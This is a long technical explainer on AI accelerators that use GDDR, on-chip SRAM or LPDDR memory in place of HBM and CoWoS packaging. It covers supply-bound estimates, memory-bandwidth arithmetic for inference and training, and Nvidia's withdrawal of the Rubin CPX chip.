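# AI accelerators that use neither HBM nor CoWoS packaging, and how much AI compute they add

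## How memory and packaging counts limit AI chip output, and which chips they miss

An AI accelerator is a chip built or sold mainly to run the matrix arithmetic of AI models. The accelerators in most large data centres, such as Nvidia's H100 and B200 and Google's TPUs, depend on two inputs that very few factories supply. One is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which feeds data to the processor quickly. The other is CoWoS, a process that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC uses to join processor and memory in a single package. Both have been in short supply since 2023, and analysts estimating how many AI chips the world can make often start by counting the supply of each.

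Some accelerators use neither HBM nor CoWoS. Nvidia sells server cards with the same kind of memory as gaming cards, Groq and Cerebras design chips that hold AI models in memory on the processor itself, and a few inference chips use mobile phone memory. Any estimate based on HBM and CoWoS supply misses these accelerators. Whether the omission matters depends on how many of them companies buy, how much work they do on the models people use, and whether some other part runs short when production grows.

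### The parts of a mainstream accelerator

An AI accelerator does its arithmetic on the logic die, a piece of silicon cut from a 12-inch wafer. Current flagship accelerators use TSMC's 3 nm and 5 nm processes (Nvidia's "4 nm" chips belong to the 5 nm family), and one wafer yields dozens of usable dies. A die of ordinary size has far too little room for the memory a large language model needs, so the model's weights, the billions of numbers learned in training, are stored in separate chips of DRAM, the ordinary working memory of computers. HBM is a special form of DRAM made of several stacked dies, and the stacks sit beside the logic die inside the package.

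CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate) packaging connects the logic die to the HBM stacks. They sit side by side on an interposer, a thin layer of silicon with dense, short connections, according to the research group Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026). Conventional packaging cannot make connections that dense. TSMC does the packaging, and SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the HBM.

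Chips use this bandwidth differently in training and inference. Training adjusts a model's weights by running the model over large amounts of data, usually on many chips that work in step for weeks. Inference uses the finished model to answer requests, and a much smaller group of chips can handle each request.

Language model inference has two stages. In prefill, the chip reads the whole prompt in parallel, so its speed tends to be limited by arithmetic. In decode, the chip produces the output one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and has to read the model's active weights from memory again for each one, so its speed tends to be limited by how fast it can read memory. The chip also stores intermediate results for each conversation, called the KV cache, so that it doesn't have to reprocess the entire text at every step. The cache grows with the length of the conversation and competes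 with the weights for memory.

The two stages can run on different hardware. Shafiq and Biewer (2026), in *The case for more fine grained tracking of compute for AI*, cite Nvidia's Rubin CPX platform, which runs the compute-heavy stage on one set of GPUs and the memory-heavy stage on another. With this split, only some of the chips need the fastest memory, which creates one of the main opportunities for accelerators without HBM.

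### The input bound

An input bound is an upper limit on accelerator output that an analyst works out from the supply of a part each accelerator needs. With three parts, the limit is the smallest of three numbers:

N ≤ min( D, H ÷ h, W × p )

Here N is the number of finished accelerators, and D is the number that the supply of working logic dies would allow. H is the supply of HBM in gigabytes, and h is the number of gigabytes each accelerator carries. W is the number of CoWoS wafers TSMC can process, and p is the number of packages that fit on one wafer.

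Suppose, using invented round numbers, that chip factories deliver 2 million working logic dies in a year, one per accelerator. Memory makers ship 120 million gigabytes of HBM, enough for 1.2 million accelerators with 100 gigabytes each. TSMC can process 50,000 CoWoS wafers with 20 packages on each, enough for 1 million accelerators. Packaging therefore limits output to 1 million. If TSMC doubles its packaging capacity, output can rise only to 1.2 million, because memory becomes the limit. If the designer then raises the memory on each accelerator to 150 gigabytes, the same HBM supply is enough for only 800,000.

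Real production also has losses. When the CoWoS step fails, the manufacturer must discard the die and the memory already in the package, so a packaging yield of 95% would cut the first answer from 1 million to 950,000. Epoch AI puts the yield of the mature version of CoWoS at 95–99%, and the share of good dies on an advanced logic wafer at roughly 50–85%, with large dies at the lower end.

In the first version of the example, there was enough logic capacity for another million dies but no packaging for them. A second designer could use that wafer capacity to make a different chip that fits on an ordinary board with ordinary memory. World output would then be 2 million accelerators. The bound of 1 million would still be correct for the chips it describes, but it would not be a limit on all AI chips.

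### Who used the world's supply in 2025

Epoch AI tried to measure how closely the real world resembled that example in 2025. It estimated what share of each input went to the four largest designers of AI chips: Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon. No company publishes these numbers, so Epoch AI inferred how many chips of each type the designers sold, mostly by dividing revenue by an estimated average price. For Nvidia and AMD, it added chips built but not yet sold, which it estimated from balance-sheet inventories. It then used die size, memory per chip and expected losses to convert the chip counts into logic wafers, CoWoS wafers and dollars of HBM.

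Chips use up their parts months before they are sold, so Epoch AI shifted the supply figures to match. It assumed that factories finish the logic die about 16 weeks before shipment and that packaging takes place about 8 weeks before. With this adjustment, the world's supply for 2025 chips came to about 3.2–3.5 million advanced logic wafers (3–5 nm), 580,000–625,000 CoWoS wafers and $31.6 billion of HBM. Because most of the inputs are uncertain, Epoch AI ran a Monte Carlo simulation, drawing each quantity at random from a plausible range and recomputing the shares many times. It reported the median with a 90% interval.

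The four designers took more than 90% of the CoWoS capacity and of the HBM by value, but only about 12% of the advanced logic wafers. Epoch AI's later version, which uses quarterly figures and a shorter lag for logic, puts the shares at about 90% for HBM, 87% for CoWoS and 10% for logic.

Some of these figures are uncertain. TSMC does not disclose its packaging capacity, so Epoch AI took year-end figures from the trade press (35,000–40,000 wafers a month at the end of 2024, 65,000–75,000 a year later) and assumed linear growth between them. Some of the outside checks are not fully independent, because the website SemiWiki is both a source for the capacity figure and a check on the shares of AMD and Google. The bank JP Morgan provides a better check. It estimated that Nvidia used 192,000 CoWoS wafers in 2024, against Epoch AI's 187,000. Its 2025 estimate for Google is 96,000 wafers, against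 Epoch AI's 81,000, though it may include other customers of Broadcom, which handles production of Google's chips. Errors of this size could move a share by several percentage points, but could not close a gap between roughly 90% and roughly 10%.

Converting market shares into a number of chips is less certain, because Epoch AI measures HBM in dollars and the bound depends on gigabytes. The revised total for 2025 is $35 billion. Epoch AI elsewhere puts the price of HBM at $10–20 per gigabyte, so $35 billion bought between 1.75 and 3.5 billion gigabytes. Nvidia's B300 carries 288 gigabytes, so that much memory would equip between 6 and 12 million of them. It would equip more than three times as many H100s, which carry 80 gigabytes each. Any maximum number of chips calculated from HBM supply therefore depends on the assumed price and on which chip is built, and either assumption can change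 the answer by a factor of two or more.

### Why analysts count memory and packaging

An input is worth counting when AI chips use nearly all of it and nobody can quickly make more. HBM and CoWoS have both met these conditions, though not always at the same time. According to Epoch AI's quarterly figures, the four designers used 98% of CoWoS supply in the last quarter of 2024 and 99% in the first quarter of 2025. TSMC then expanded CoWoS production, and their share settled at 83–86%. Their share of HBM rose from 64–68% during 2024 to 92% in the third quarter of 2025 and 97% in the fourth, as Nvidia moved to chips with far more memory and US export controls shut out Chinese buyers.

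The quarterly figures are less reliable than the annual totals. The 97% in particular depends on assumptions about Nvidia's inventory at the end of the year, which included some HBM for chips that had not yet been made. But the direction agrees with what SK Hynix and Micron said at the time, which was that they had sold their whole output for the year.

Logic wafers, unlike HBM and CoWoS, were in heavy demand outside AI. Phones, PCs and networking equipment use the same 3 nm and 5 nm processes, and Apple alone probably used more 3 nm wafers than the four AI designers together. The factories were already busy, but Epoch AI calls logic a "softer constraint" because AI companies could get more wafers by outbidding phone makers. They couldn't do the same for HBM or CoWoS, since no other industry held a large supply. Epoch expects the logic supply to tighten over the next few years as new chips,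 such as Nvidia's Rubin, move to 3 nm.

The 2025 figures leave considerable room for chips that need only logic wafers, an ordinary package and some other memory. Twelve per cent of 3.2–3.5 million wafers is about 400,000, so nearly 3 million went elsewhere. That is a ceiling for HBM-free accelerators, not a forecast. A designer who can do without HBM also avoids the wait for it and the largest component cost, since HBM made up about 60% of the $52 billion that the four designers spent on chip components in 2025.

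### The three families outside the count

Three kinds of accelerator take this route, and they differ in where they keep the model:

- **GDDR.** Cards such as Nvidia's L40S and RTX PRO line use graphics memory (GDDR), DRAM chips that sit on the circuit board around the processor, as in a gaming card.
- **SRAM.** Groq and Cerebras keep the model in SRAM, memory built from transistors on the processor die itself, which is very fast but takes up so much silicon that a large model needs many chips or a very large one.
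- **LPDDR.** Some inference chips use LPDDR, the low-power DRAM of phones, which offers a lot of capacity per dollar at modest speed.

None of these chips uses HBM or CoWoS, so they could appear only in the logic column of Epoch AI's tables, where they are not listed separately. Epoch AI does not track Groq, among others, and the chip count behind its figures leaves out Nvidia's lower-end data-centre cards. Any advanced wafers used for such chips fall into a remainder labelled "Other", which also includes iPhone processors. Epoch AI advises readers to treat that remainder as only a rough signal, and it cannot be used to estimate HBM-free output because it also includes unused capacity and the model's errors.

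### Why one measure of compute is not enough

Analysts usually add up such different chips in H100-equivalents (H100e). A chip's H100e value is its peak arithmetic rate divided by that of one Nvidia H100 at the same number precision (bits per value), so the unit accounts for newer chips doing more. For example, Epoch AI's *AI chips* page records that Broadcom shipped roughly 800,000 TPUs in its third fiscal quarter of 2026, equal to 2 million H100e, or about 2.5 each. The number of chips had grown by about 65% from the quarter before, while the compute had doubled.

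H100e is a reasonable unit for chips of broadly similar design. But it counts only peak arithmetic, so it is a poor guide to usable compute, the work a chip can do on real models. Shafiq and Biewer note that well-optimised workloads typically reach 35–50% of a chip's peak, and less careful ones as little as 10–20%. This shortfall matters for comparisons because it varies with memory and the links between chips, and HBM-free designs differ from other chips in both.

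Even among Nvidia's own HBM chips, arithmetic speed can be a poor guide to inference capacity. In *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*, Li (2026) built an index for Epoch AI that accounts for memory and chip-to-chip communication as well as arithmetic. According to Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026), the index rates a GB300, Nvidia's B300 as sold in its rack systems, at about 25 times an H100 for agentic work, in which a model carries out long tasks in many steps, although its 8-bit arithmetic is only 2.5 times as fast. Part of the difference comes from the links between chips. A GB300 in a rack that connects 72 chips has about 1.9 times the modelled capacity of a B300 in a server that connects eight, although both use the same generation of silicon. The 25-fold figure is a modelled result for one type of work, and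 other workloads would give other ratios. The two measures also differ for the world total, where agentic capacity grew 4.6-fold in a year while 8-bit compute grew 2.6-fold, according to Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*.

An H100e figure based on arithmetic can overstate or understate the performance of an HBM-free chip. It can be too high for a graphics-memory card, which may have plenty of arithmetic capacity but too little bandwidth to use it during decode. An SRAM chip may have high bandwidth and comparatively little arithmetic capacity, so its figure can be too low. Measuring HBM bandwidth instead would not help, because Shafiq and Biewer point out that Groq's chip would then score zero, although its on-chip memory moves data at 150 terabytes per second.

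Interactivity, the number of tokens per second that each user receives, is a further complication. Operators can raise a machine's total output by serving more requests at once, but each user then gets fewer tokens per second. Nexithon Technologies reports figures that the benchmarking body MLCommons published in November 2026 for Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72. With 1,536 requests at a time, the system produced about 48,900 tokens per second, but each user got only 32, and one request in ten waited more than nine seconds for its first token. With five requests at a time, each user got 161 tokens per second and the total fell to about 800. A company that sells overnight document processing would choose a system for its total output, while one that sells a coding assistant would give much more weight to the speed each user gets.

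## Engineering arithmetic: what inference needs from memory

The speed each user gets depends mostly on how fast the chips can read their memory, and the number of users depends on how much that memory can hold. A few datasheet figures are enough to estimate the upper limits on both. Real systems run below these limits, but the estimates show where HBM matters most and where a designer could do without it.

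### The roofline model

During decode, a chip does two operations per token with each weight it reads, one multiplication and one addition. If each weight is one byte (8 bits) and the chip is working on a single token, it does two operations for every byte it reads. Engineers call this ratio arithmetic intensity.

The roofline model, which Williams and colleagues published in 2009 and *GQLA* (2026) applies to decode, uses intensity to find the highest rate at which a chip can calculate:

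attainable rate = min( peak rate, bandwidth × intensity )

Rates are in operations per second and bandwidth is in bytes per second. At low intensity the chip spends most of its time waiting for data, so the work is memory-bound. As intensity rises, the attainable rate rises in proportion until it reaches the chip's peak, and beyond that the work is compute-bound. The intensity at this balance point equals the peak rate divided by the bandwidth.

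Nvidia lists the H100's memory bandwidth as 3.35 terabytes per second (TB/s) and its peak speed as 3,958 trillion 8-bit operations per second. That peak assumes that half the weights are zeros the chip can skip. Without that assumption, the peak is 1,979 trillion, which gives a balance point of about 590 operations per byte. Decode for one user performs two operations per byte, so it can use only about 0.3% of the H100's peak speed.

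In prefill, the chip can read each weight once and use it for every token in the prompt. A prompt of 8,000 tokens therefore allows 16,000 operations per byte of weights. For that prompt and a model with 70 billion parameters, the H100 would need at least 0.57 seconds for the arithmetic but only 0.02 seconds to read the weights. The difference between prefill and decode is smaller in some models. *FengHuang* (2025) reports that Alibaba's Qwen3 moves roughly 100 times as much data per operation in decode as in prefill, and that sparser models are making prefill more memory-bound.

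The balance point varies enormously between the chips that use HBM and those that don't:

| Chip | Memory | Bandwidth | Peak rate (trillion operations per second) | Balance point (operations per byte) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 (HBM) | 80 GB | 3.35 TB/s | 1,979 | 590 |
| L40S (GDDR) | 48 GB | 0.864 TB/s | 733 | 850 |
| Groq 3 (SRAM) | 0.5 GB | 150 TB/s | about 1,230 | 8 |
| Cerebras WSE-3 (SRAM) | 44 GB | 21,000 TB/s | 15,600 | 0.74 |

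The L40S figures come from a datasheet that Cisco hosts. The Groq 3 figures come from the product page of Nvidia, which now sells the chip, except for the arithmetic figure, which is derived from Nvidia's figure for a rack of 256 chips. The memory and bandwidth of the WSE-3, a chip the size of a wafer, come from Cerebras' *The Wafer-Scale Advantage*. Cerebras advertises 125,000 trillion operations per second, but Xie, Nanos and Kan (2026), in *Cerebras — Faster Tokens Please*, divide this by eight because that rate applies only if the chip can skip seven of every eight operations.

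An L40S has 37% of the H100's arithmetic throughput but only 26% of its memory bandwidth, so it comes closer to the H100 in prefill than in decode. The SRAM chips have so much bandwidth that arithmetic can become the limit even in decode.

### The speed limit for one user

In memory-bound work, the chip performs bandwidth × intensity operations per second. Dividing by the operations needed per token gives the number of tokens per second. Intensity is itself operations per token divided by bytes per token, so the operations cancel:

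tokens per second ≤ total bandwidth ÷ bytes read per token

A dense model uses all its weights for every token, so one with 70 billion 8-bit parameters must read 70 GB each time, not yet counting the KV cache. One H100 has a memory bandwidth of 3,350 GB per second, so it can do this at most 48 times per second. Two L40S cards, with a combined 1,728 GB per second, can do it at most 25 times per second. Two Cerebras wafers, with a combined 42 million GB per second, can do it at most 600,000 times per second.

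The figures for two chips assume that both read from memory at the same time. This requires the operator to split every layer of the model between the chips, which then have to combine their results several times per layer. The operator can instead put the first half of the layers on one chip and the second half on the other. This needs much less communication, but each token has to pass through the chips in turn, so only one chip's bandwidth serves a single user at any moment. With this arrangement, the ceiling for the two L40S cards falls to 12 tokens per second.

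Cerebras splits models by layer because the links between its wafers are slow. That halves the ceiling to 300,000, and at two operations per byte, the wafers' arithmetic throughput would lower it further, to about 110,000. Even this is far above the speeds that Cerebras offers, which Xie and colleagues describe as thousands of tokens per second.

### Why real speeds are lower

Much of the gap comes from delays that faster memory cannot shorten. Davies, Crago and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient LLM Inference*, a study from Nvidia's research group, add these to the roofline:

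time per token = max( arithmetic time, memory time ) + waiting time

The waiting time includes the exchanges of results that chips must complete before any can continue. Davies and colleagues assume three such exchanges per layer, each taking 1.5 microseconds when more than 16 chips work together. Meta's Llama 3 70B has 80 layers, so the exchanges take 0.36 milliseconds per token. That alone would limit the system to about 2,800 tokens per second, even with infinitely fast memory. A hypothetical wafer designed for fast exchanges would take 0.8 microseconds for each, which would raise the limit to about 5,200 tokens per second.

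Extra bandwidth therefore brings diminishing returns. Davies and colleagues found large gains from doubling or quadrupling the bandwidth of current HBM systems, but much smaller ones after that. Cerebras, for example, advertises that its newer CS-4 system has about 2,000 times the memory bandwidth of Nvidia's Rubin but is only up to 30 times faster than GPUs (Xie, Shan and Chu, 2026, *Cerebras's Next Generation CS-4*).

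Ordinary GPUs also lose time to software. Chen (2026), in *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited*, measured decode for a single user on several Nvidia chips. With a 7-billion-parameter model and a context of 2,048 tokens, the L40S reached 72% of its bandwidth ceiling and the H100 only 27%. The H100 has 3.9 times the bandwidth, but by these percentages it was only about 1.45 times as fast. With 16,384 tokens of context, it was about 1.9 times as fast.

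Chen attributes the H100's loss to the time the host processor takes to launch the many small programs that make up each step. Recording the whole sequence and replaying it made the H100 26% faster, but the much slower L4 only 3% faster. Even then, the H100 took more than twice the theoretical minimum time, so launch delays can explain only part of the gap. The percentages also shouldn't be applied to a 70-billion-parameter model, where each program does more work and the fixed delays matter less.

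### Serving many users at once

Operators rarely run a large GPU for one user. They process requests in batches, so that the chip reads the weights once and produces a token for every user in the batch. Ten users bring the intensity of the work on the weights from two operations per byte to 20. Each user still has a separate KV cache, however, and the chip has to read all of them at every step:

total tokens per second ≤ users × bandwidth ÷ ( weights + users × cache per user )

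The memory that remains after loading the weights limits the number of users. TrendForce's *Why AI Inference Is Quietly Rewriting the Memory Market* (2026) gives the standard formula for the cache:

cache = 2 × layers × KV heads × head dimension × tokens × users × bytes per value

The 2 is there because the model stores two sets of numbers, called keys and values. Llama 3 70B has 80 layers and 8 KV heads with a dimension of 128, so at one byte per value the cache takes about 164 kilobytes per token. A conversation of 8,000 tokens takes 1.3 GB. With the same 70 GB of weights as before, the limits are:

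| Hardware | Conversations that fit | Tokens per second for each | Total tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| One H100 | 7 | 42 | about 300 |
| Two L40S | 19 | 18 | about 350 |
| Two H100s | 68 | 42 | about 2,900 |

The two L40S cards have slightly higher total throughput than one H100, despite having half the bandwidth, because they have 26 GB left for caches, compared with 10 GB on the H100. However, each user gets less than half the speed, and two H100s have about eight times the total throughput of the two L40S cards. Communication between the cards would lower the L40S figure, since their PCIe connection carries 64 GB per second, compared with 900 for the H100's NVLink. Real software also needs some working memory, which would take up a larger share of the single H100's 10 GB than of the L40S pair's 26 GB.

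Batching, or serving many users at once, is the main reason HBM chips can serve users cheaply. Davies and colleagues modelled 128 HBM chips running Llama 3 70B with short contexts. Larger batches raised output per watt almost 30-fold while reducing each user's speed only from 2,059 to 1,913 tokens per second. Adding users until the memory was full raised total output to about 822,000 tokens per second but cut each user's speed to 42. Longer contexts reduce the benefit of batching because the users' caches fill the memory sooner.

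### Mixture-of-experts models and smaller weights

A mixture-of-experts model divides much of each layer into separate blocks, called experts, and uses only a few of them for each token. At 4 bits (half a byte) per parameter, a model with one trillion parameters that uses 32 billion for each token would take up 500 GB but read only 16 GB per token. The bandwidth of one L40S would allow 54 tokens per second, compared with fewer than two for a dense model of the same size. The model would not fit on one card, so an operator would have to spread it over several.

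Sparse models make slower memory more practical for a single user, but they gain less from small batches because different users need different experts. Suppose each token uses 8 of the 256 experts in a layer, chosen at random. One user needs about 3% of the experts, and 32 users together need about 64%. Serving the 32 users together therefore means reading about two-thirds as much expert data as serving them separately. In a dense model, the same batch would mean reading only 1/32 as much weight data. The reduction for sparse models grows in larger batches, when almost every expert is in use and several users share each one.

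Storing weights in fewer bits reduces the memory a model needs and raises its maximum speed. Going from 8 bits to 4 shrinks the 70-billion-parameter model from 70 GB to 35 GB, which doubles all the bandwidth ceilings. The model then fits on one L40S, with a ceiling of 25 tokens per second, or on one Cerebras wafer.

The software has to support the smaller format efficiently, or much of the gain disappears. Going from 16-bit to 4-bit weights should make memory-bound decode almost four times as fast. Chen tried three 4-bit methods with the same model on the L4, a small GDDR card, and they made decode 1.05, 1.4 and 3.6 times as fast.

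### How many chips a model needs

The capacity calculation is simpler. A chip cannot use its bandwidth on weights it has no room to store, so the minimum number of chips is the size of the model divided by the memory on each one. For the trillion-parameter model at 4 bits, with no KV cache at all, the results are:

| Hardware | Memory on each | Minimum number for 500 GB |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia B300 (HBM) | 288 GB | 2 |
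| L40S (GDDR) | 48 GB | 11 |
| Cerebras WSE-3 (SRAM) | 44 GB | 12 |
| Groq 3 (SRAM) | 0.5 GB | 1,000 |

The thousand Groq chips would fill almost four racks. Ma and Patterson (2026), in *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware*, argue that on-chip memory alone is no longer enough, and point out that both Groq and Cerebras later had to add external DRAM. SRAM can still work for a large service, which would need many chips anyway, but the operator must buy a large system before serving the first user and find enough users to keep it busy.

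LPDDR, the memory used in phones, has the opposite strengths. Ma and Patterson give rough figures of 16 GB, 51 GB per second and 3 watts for one LPDDR5 module. Thirty-two modules would hold the 500 GB model, provide 1.6 TB/s of bandwidth and use less than 100 watts. Eleven stacks of HBM4, the newest generation of HBM, would hold about the same amount and provide 18 TB/s, but would use 440 watts. With the LPDDR modules, the sparse model that reads 16 GB per token could generate about 100 tokens per second for one user. A dense model of the same size could generate only about three.

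Long contexts increase all these requirements. Xie and colleagues collected about 432,000 requests from coding tools and found a median length of about 96,000 tokens. For Llama 3 70B, a cache of that length takes about 16 GB. The H100 that had room for seven short conversations could not hold one cache of this size, and the two L40S cards could hold one. For Llama 3 405B, Davies and colleagues calculate that 32 users with 64,000 tokens each need 504 GB of cache. With the weights, the total is 881 GB, which would fill more than 20 wafers.

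Newer models compress the cache, so these Llama figures are too high for some of them. For DeepSeek V4 Pro, which has 1.6 trillion parameters, Xie and colleagues estimate that a context of one million tokens requires about 20 wafers. The weights, which are 800 GB at 4 bits, take up nearly all of that space. Serving 256 requests at once would take about 40 wafers. Operators can also move inactive caches to ordinary server memory or solid-state drives, as TrendForce describes, but the chip needs fast access to the caches it is using.

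### Why training asks for more

Training, like prefill, processes many tokens in parallel, so it needs less memory bandwidth per operation than decode. Training is difficult for HBM-free chips because they have to store and exchange a large amount of data.

In inference the weights don't change, so the chip can store them in one compact copy. In training, the chips also have to store gradients, which indicate how each weight should change, and the optimizer state, a record of earlier changes. A common method with 16-bit weights takes 16 bytes per parameter:

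- 2 bytes for the weight
- 2 bytes for its gradient
- 4 bytes for a more precise copy of the weight
- 8 bytes for two running averages

A 70-billion-parameter model then needs 1,120 GB, against 70 GB for 8-bit inference. Holding that much takes 14 H100s or 24 L40S cards before counting activations, the intermediate results that the chips keep until they calculate the gradients. *Scaling the Memory Wall* (Patel, Xie and Bennett, 2025) mentions ways to save memory, such as discarding activations and recomputing them later, or moving the optimizer state to other memory. These require extra arithmetic or data transfer.

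Chips that train on different parts of the data must also combine their gradients after each step. This model's gradients take up 140 GB at 16 bits. Sending them once would take about 4.4 seconds over the L40S's PCIe connection and 0.3 seconds over the H100's NVLink. These times use half of each connection's advertised rate, because that rate counts both directions. Training software divides the work among chips and overlaps some of it with other calculations, so the actual delay can be shorter, but PCIe is still 14 times slower than NVLink. Inference produces no gradients, so a server can run a separate copy of the model on each small group of chips without this exchange.

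For these reasons, HBM is generally easier to replace in inference than in training. An operator can choose a smaller model, use fewer bits per number, accept a lower speed or give the GDDR cards only the prefill work. Training without HBM is possible on a system designed for it, such as the Cerebras CS-3, which is sold with up to 1.2 million GB of external memory for training. Reinforcement learning, now a major part of training, requires models to generate large amounts of text, so the two markets are also less separate than they were. HBM-free chips could do some of that generation even if other chips update the weights.

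### Software, price and use

Calculations from datasheets don't account for how well software uses a chip. Nvidia's H100 page cites benchmark results from April 2026 in which the newer B200 generated a million tokens for about $0.02, compared with $0.09 on an H100, at broadly similar speeds per user. But the B200 ran Nvidia's own inference software and the H100 ran the open-source vLLM, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the saving came from the chip.

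Price can also reverse a ranking based on speed. Xie and colleagues estimate that a customer could buy five Nvidia GB300 racks for the price of 24 Cerebras CS-3 systems. The racks would have about 100 times as much memory, so they could serve many more users, though each user would get a slower response.

The amount of work a chip does also depends on whether demand matches its strengths. A company that buys separate machines for prefill and decode fixes their ratio at purchase. Xie and colleagues note that reasoning models increased the need for decode, and that AI agents then reduced the need for prefill by reusing stored caches. An operator with only GPUs can reassign them when demand shifts, while specialised chips may sit idle.

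## Chip specifications: cards and ASICs that use GDDR or LPDDR

Graphics cards have placed memory on the circuit board around the processor for decades. Intel, Qualcomm and Meta have used the same layout with LPDDR, the memory used in phones, in some cases for ASICs, which are chips designed for one kind of work. The number of wires an ordinary board can carry between processor and memory, and the speed of each wire, limit how fast data can move between them.

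### Fewer, faster wires

The bandwidth of a memory system, in bytes per second, is:

bandwidth = data wires × bits per second on each wire ÷ 8

The H100 has five working stacks of HBM with 1,024 data wires each, or 5,120 in total. Each wire has to carry only about 5.2 billion bits per second for the chip to reach its bandwidth of 3,350 GB per second. Nvidia's newer graphics-memory card for servers, the RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell Server Edition, has only 512 data wires, according to a reseller's listing, Source Code's *NVIDIA RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell Server Edition*. The Nvidia datasheet in Akamai's *RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell Server Edition* gives the card's bandwidth as 1,597 GB per second, so each wire carries about 25 billion bits per second, nearly five times as many as in the H100.

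The number of wires between the processor and memory determines the packaging. The H100's 5,120 wires need a silicon interposer, but a 512-wire bus can run through the solder balls of a standard package and across the circuit board. The card maker buys the processor and memory as separate finished parts and solders both to the board, with no CoWoS step.

GDDR7, the current generation of graphics memory, gets some of its speed from using three voltage levels on each wire instead of GDDR6's two, so it can send three bits in every two signals. Such fast signals weaken and blur with distance, so the memory chips have to sit within a few centimetres of the processor. Each connection also takes up space at the edge of the die, and sending data across a board uses more energy per bit than sending it over HBM's shorter connections. These limits make it hard for GDDR to match HBM's bandwidth by adding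 wires.

They also limit capacity. A GDDR7 chip has 32 data wires, so a 512-wire bus has room for 16 chips, or 48 GB with the 3 GB chips that Nvidia uses on the RTX PRO. Nvidia reaches 96 GB by mounting 16 more chips on the back of the board. Each pair of chips shares 32 wires, so capacity doubles but bandwidth stays the same.

### Graphics cards beside HBM chips

The table compares three graphics-memory cards with the H100 and the B300. The B300 is the HBM flagship of the Blackwell generation, which also includes the two newer graphics-memory cards. Arithmetic rates are for dense 8-bit work, meaning the chip skips no operations, and link speeds are totals for both directions.

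| Chip | Memory | Bandwidth | Dense 8-bit rate (trillion operations per second) | Power | Link to other chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L40S | 48 GB GDDR6 | 0.86 TB/s | 733 | 350 W | 64 GB/s (PCIe) |
| RTX PRO 6000 Server | 96 GB GDDR7 | 1.6 TB/s | about 1,000 | 400–600 W | 128 GB/s (PCIe) |
| RTX 5090 (gaming) | 32 GB GDDR7 | 1.8 TB/s | about 840 | 575 W | 128 GB/s (PCIe) |
| H100 | 80 GB HBM | 3.35 TB/s | 1,979 | 700 W | 900 GB/s (NVLink) |
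| B300 | 288 GB HBM | 8 TB/s | about 5,000 | 1,400 W | 1,800 GB/s (NVLink) |

The RTX PRO's rate of 1,000 trillion operations per second is a quarter of what Nvidia advertises for the workstation version, which has the same processor. Nvidia's figure of 4,000 trillion is for 4-bit arithmetic and assumes that the chip can skip half the operations, so we halve it once for each assumption. The RTX 5090's rate is a best case, because Nvidia halves it on gaming cards when the chip keeps its running totals at 32-bit precision. The licence for Nvidia's gaming drivers also forbids most use in data centres.

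The L40S is further behind HBM chips in memory bandwidth than in arithmetic. With GDDR7, the RTX PRO is about equally far behind in both. It has about half the H100's arithmetic rate and just under half its bandwidth, and about a fifth of the B300's on both measures. Its links are much further behind, at a seventh of the H100's speed and a fourteenth of the B300's. Nvidia's newest HBM chip, Rubin, is further ahead on all three, with about 22 TB/s of bandwidth and an 8-bit rate of 17,500 trillion operations per second.

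On paper, two RTX PRO cards match an H100 in arithmetic speed, nearly match it in memory bandwidth, and have more than twice the memory. But they use up to 1,200 watts, compared with the H100's 700, and have to exchange data over PCIe, the standard connection for expansion cards.

That connection can slow prefill. If an operator splits each layer of Llama 3 70B between two cards and sends them an 8,000-token prompt, the cards have to combine 8,192 numbers per token after each half-layer, or 0.13 GB at 16 bits. The model's 80 layers require 160 of these exchanges, or 21 GB in each direction. Two RTX PRO cards would need at least 0.56 seconds for the arithmetic and another 0.33 seconds for the exchanges, unless the software can overlap the two. Two H100s would need 0.28 seconds for the arithmetic and 0.05 seconds for the exchanges.

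Putting half the layers on each card instead cuts the traffic to 0.13 GB, which takes about two milliseconds to transfer. Total throughput barely drops, because one card can start a new prompt while the other finishes the previous one, but each prompt takes longer to process. Slow links therefore hurt performance most when a large model has to answer one user quickly.

Mixture-of-experts models add to the traffic, because tokens have to travel to the chips that hold their experts. In a press session transcribed in Tom's Hardware's *GTC 2026* (2026), Ian Buck, Nvidia's vice-president for large-scale and scientific computing, gave this as the reason for the company's dedicated links. He said NVLink has 10 to 20 times the bandwidth of the PCIe connection on the same board.

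### Rubin CPX, the GDDR chip that Nvidia withdrew

In September 2025 Nvidia announced Rubin CPX, a chip with graphics memory for the largest AI data centres. Shafiq and Biewer cite it as an example of splitting inference between two kinds of GPU. *Rubin CPX*, a reference page on Glenn K. Lockwood's website, lists 128 GB of GDDR7 and 30,000 trillion 4-bit operations per second, a figure that probably includes operations the chip skips. The chip also had extra circuits for attention, the part of the model that relates each token to earlier ones and accounts for most of the work on very long prompts. Nvidia planned to release it at the end of 2026.

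CPX was meant for prefill, where slow memory does little harm. If half the advertised rate was available for dense work and the memory was as fast as the RTX 5090's, the balance point would have been about 8,300 operations per byte. With 4-bit weights, each prompt token adds four operations per byte, so about 2,100 tokens would have kept the chip fully busy. Prompts for coding tools are often far longer, although the software can reuse stored caches for much of the text.

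Nvidia then licensed technology from Groq and changed its plans. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia removes Rubin CPX accelerators from its roadmap* (2026) noted that CPX was missing from the keynote and slides at GTC, Nvidia's conference in March 2026. The racks Nvidia (2026) listed that day included one with Groq 3 chips and none with CPX.

Buck confirmed the change, telling reporters "we've pulled CPX". According to the Tom's Hardware transcript, he said the engineering effort involved meant Nvidia could bring only so many chips to market that year, and it wanted to concentrate on faster decode. He said existing GPUs were sufficient for prefill, and customers who wanted a quicker first token could add more of them. Buck still called CPX "a good idea" and said Nvidia would think about it more for the next generation.

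Press accounts differ on whether Nvidia cancelled or delayed Rubin CPX. Lockwood's page describes the chip as cancelled, while Zuhair reported in *NVIDIA's Rubin CPX Is Off the Roadmap, Replaced by Groq LPUs* that it might return in 2028 with the Feynman generation. Buck's remarks are consistent with Nvidia postponing the idea, but they don't commit the company to a product or a date. Either way, any estimate of HBM-free output for 2026 should include no CPX chips.

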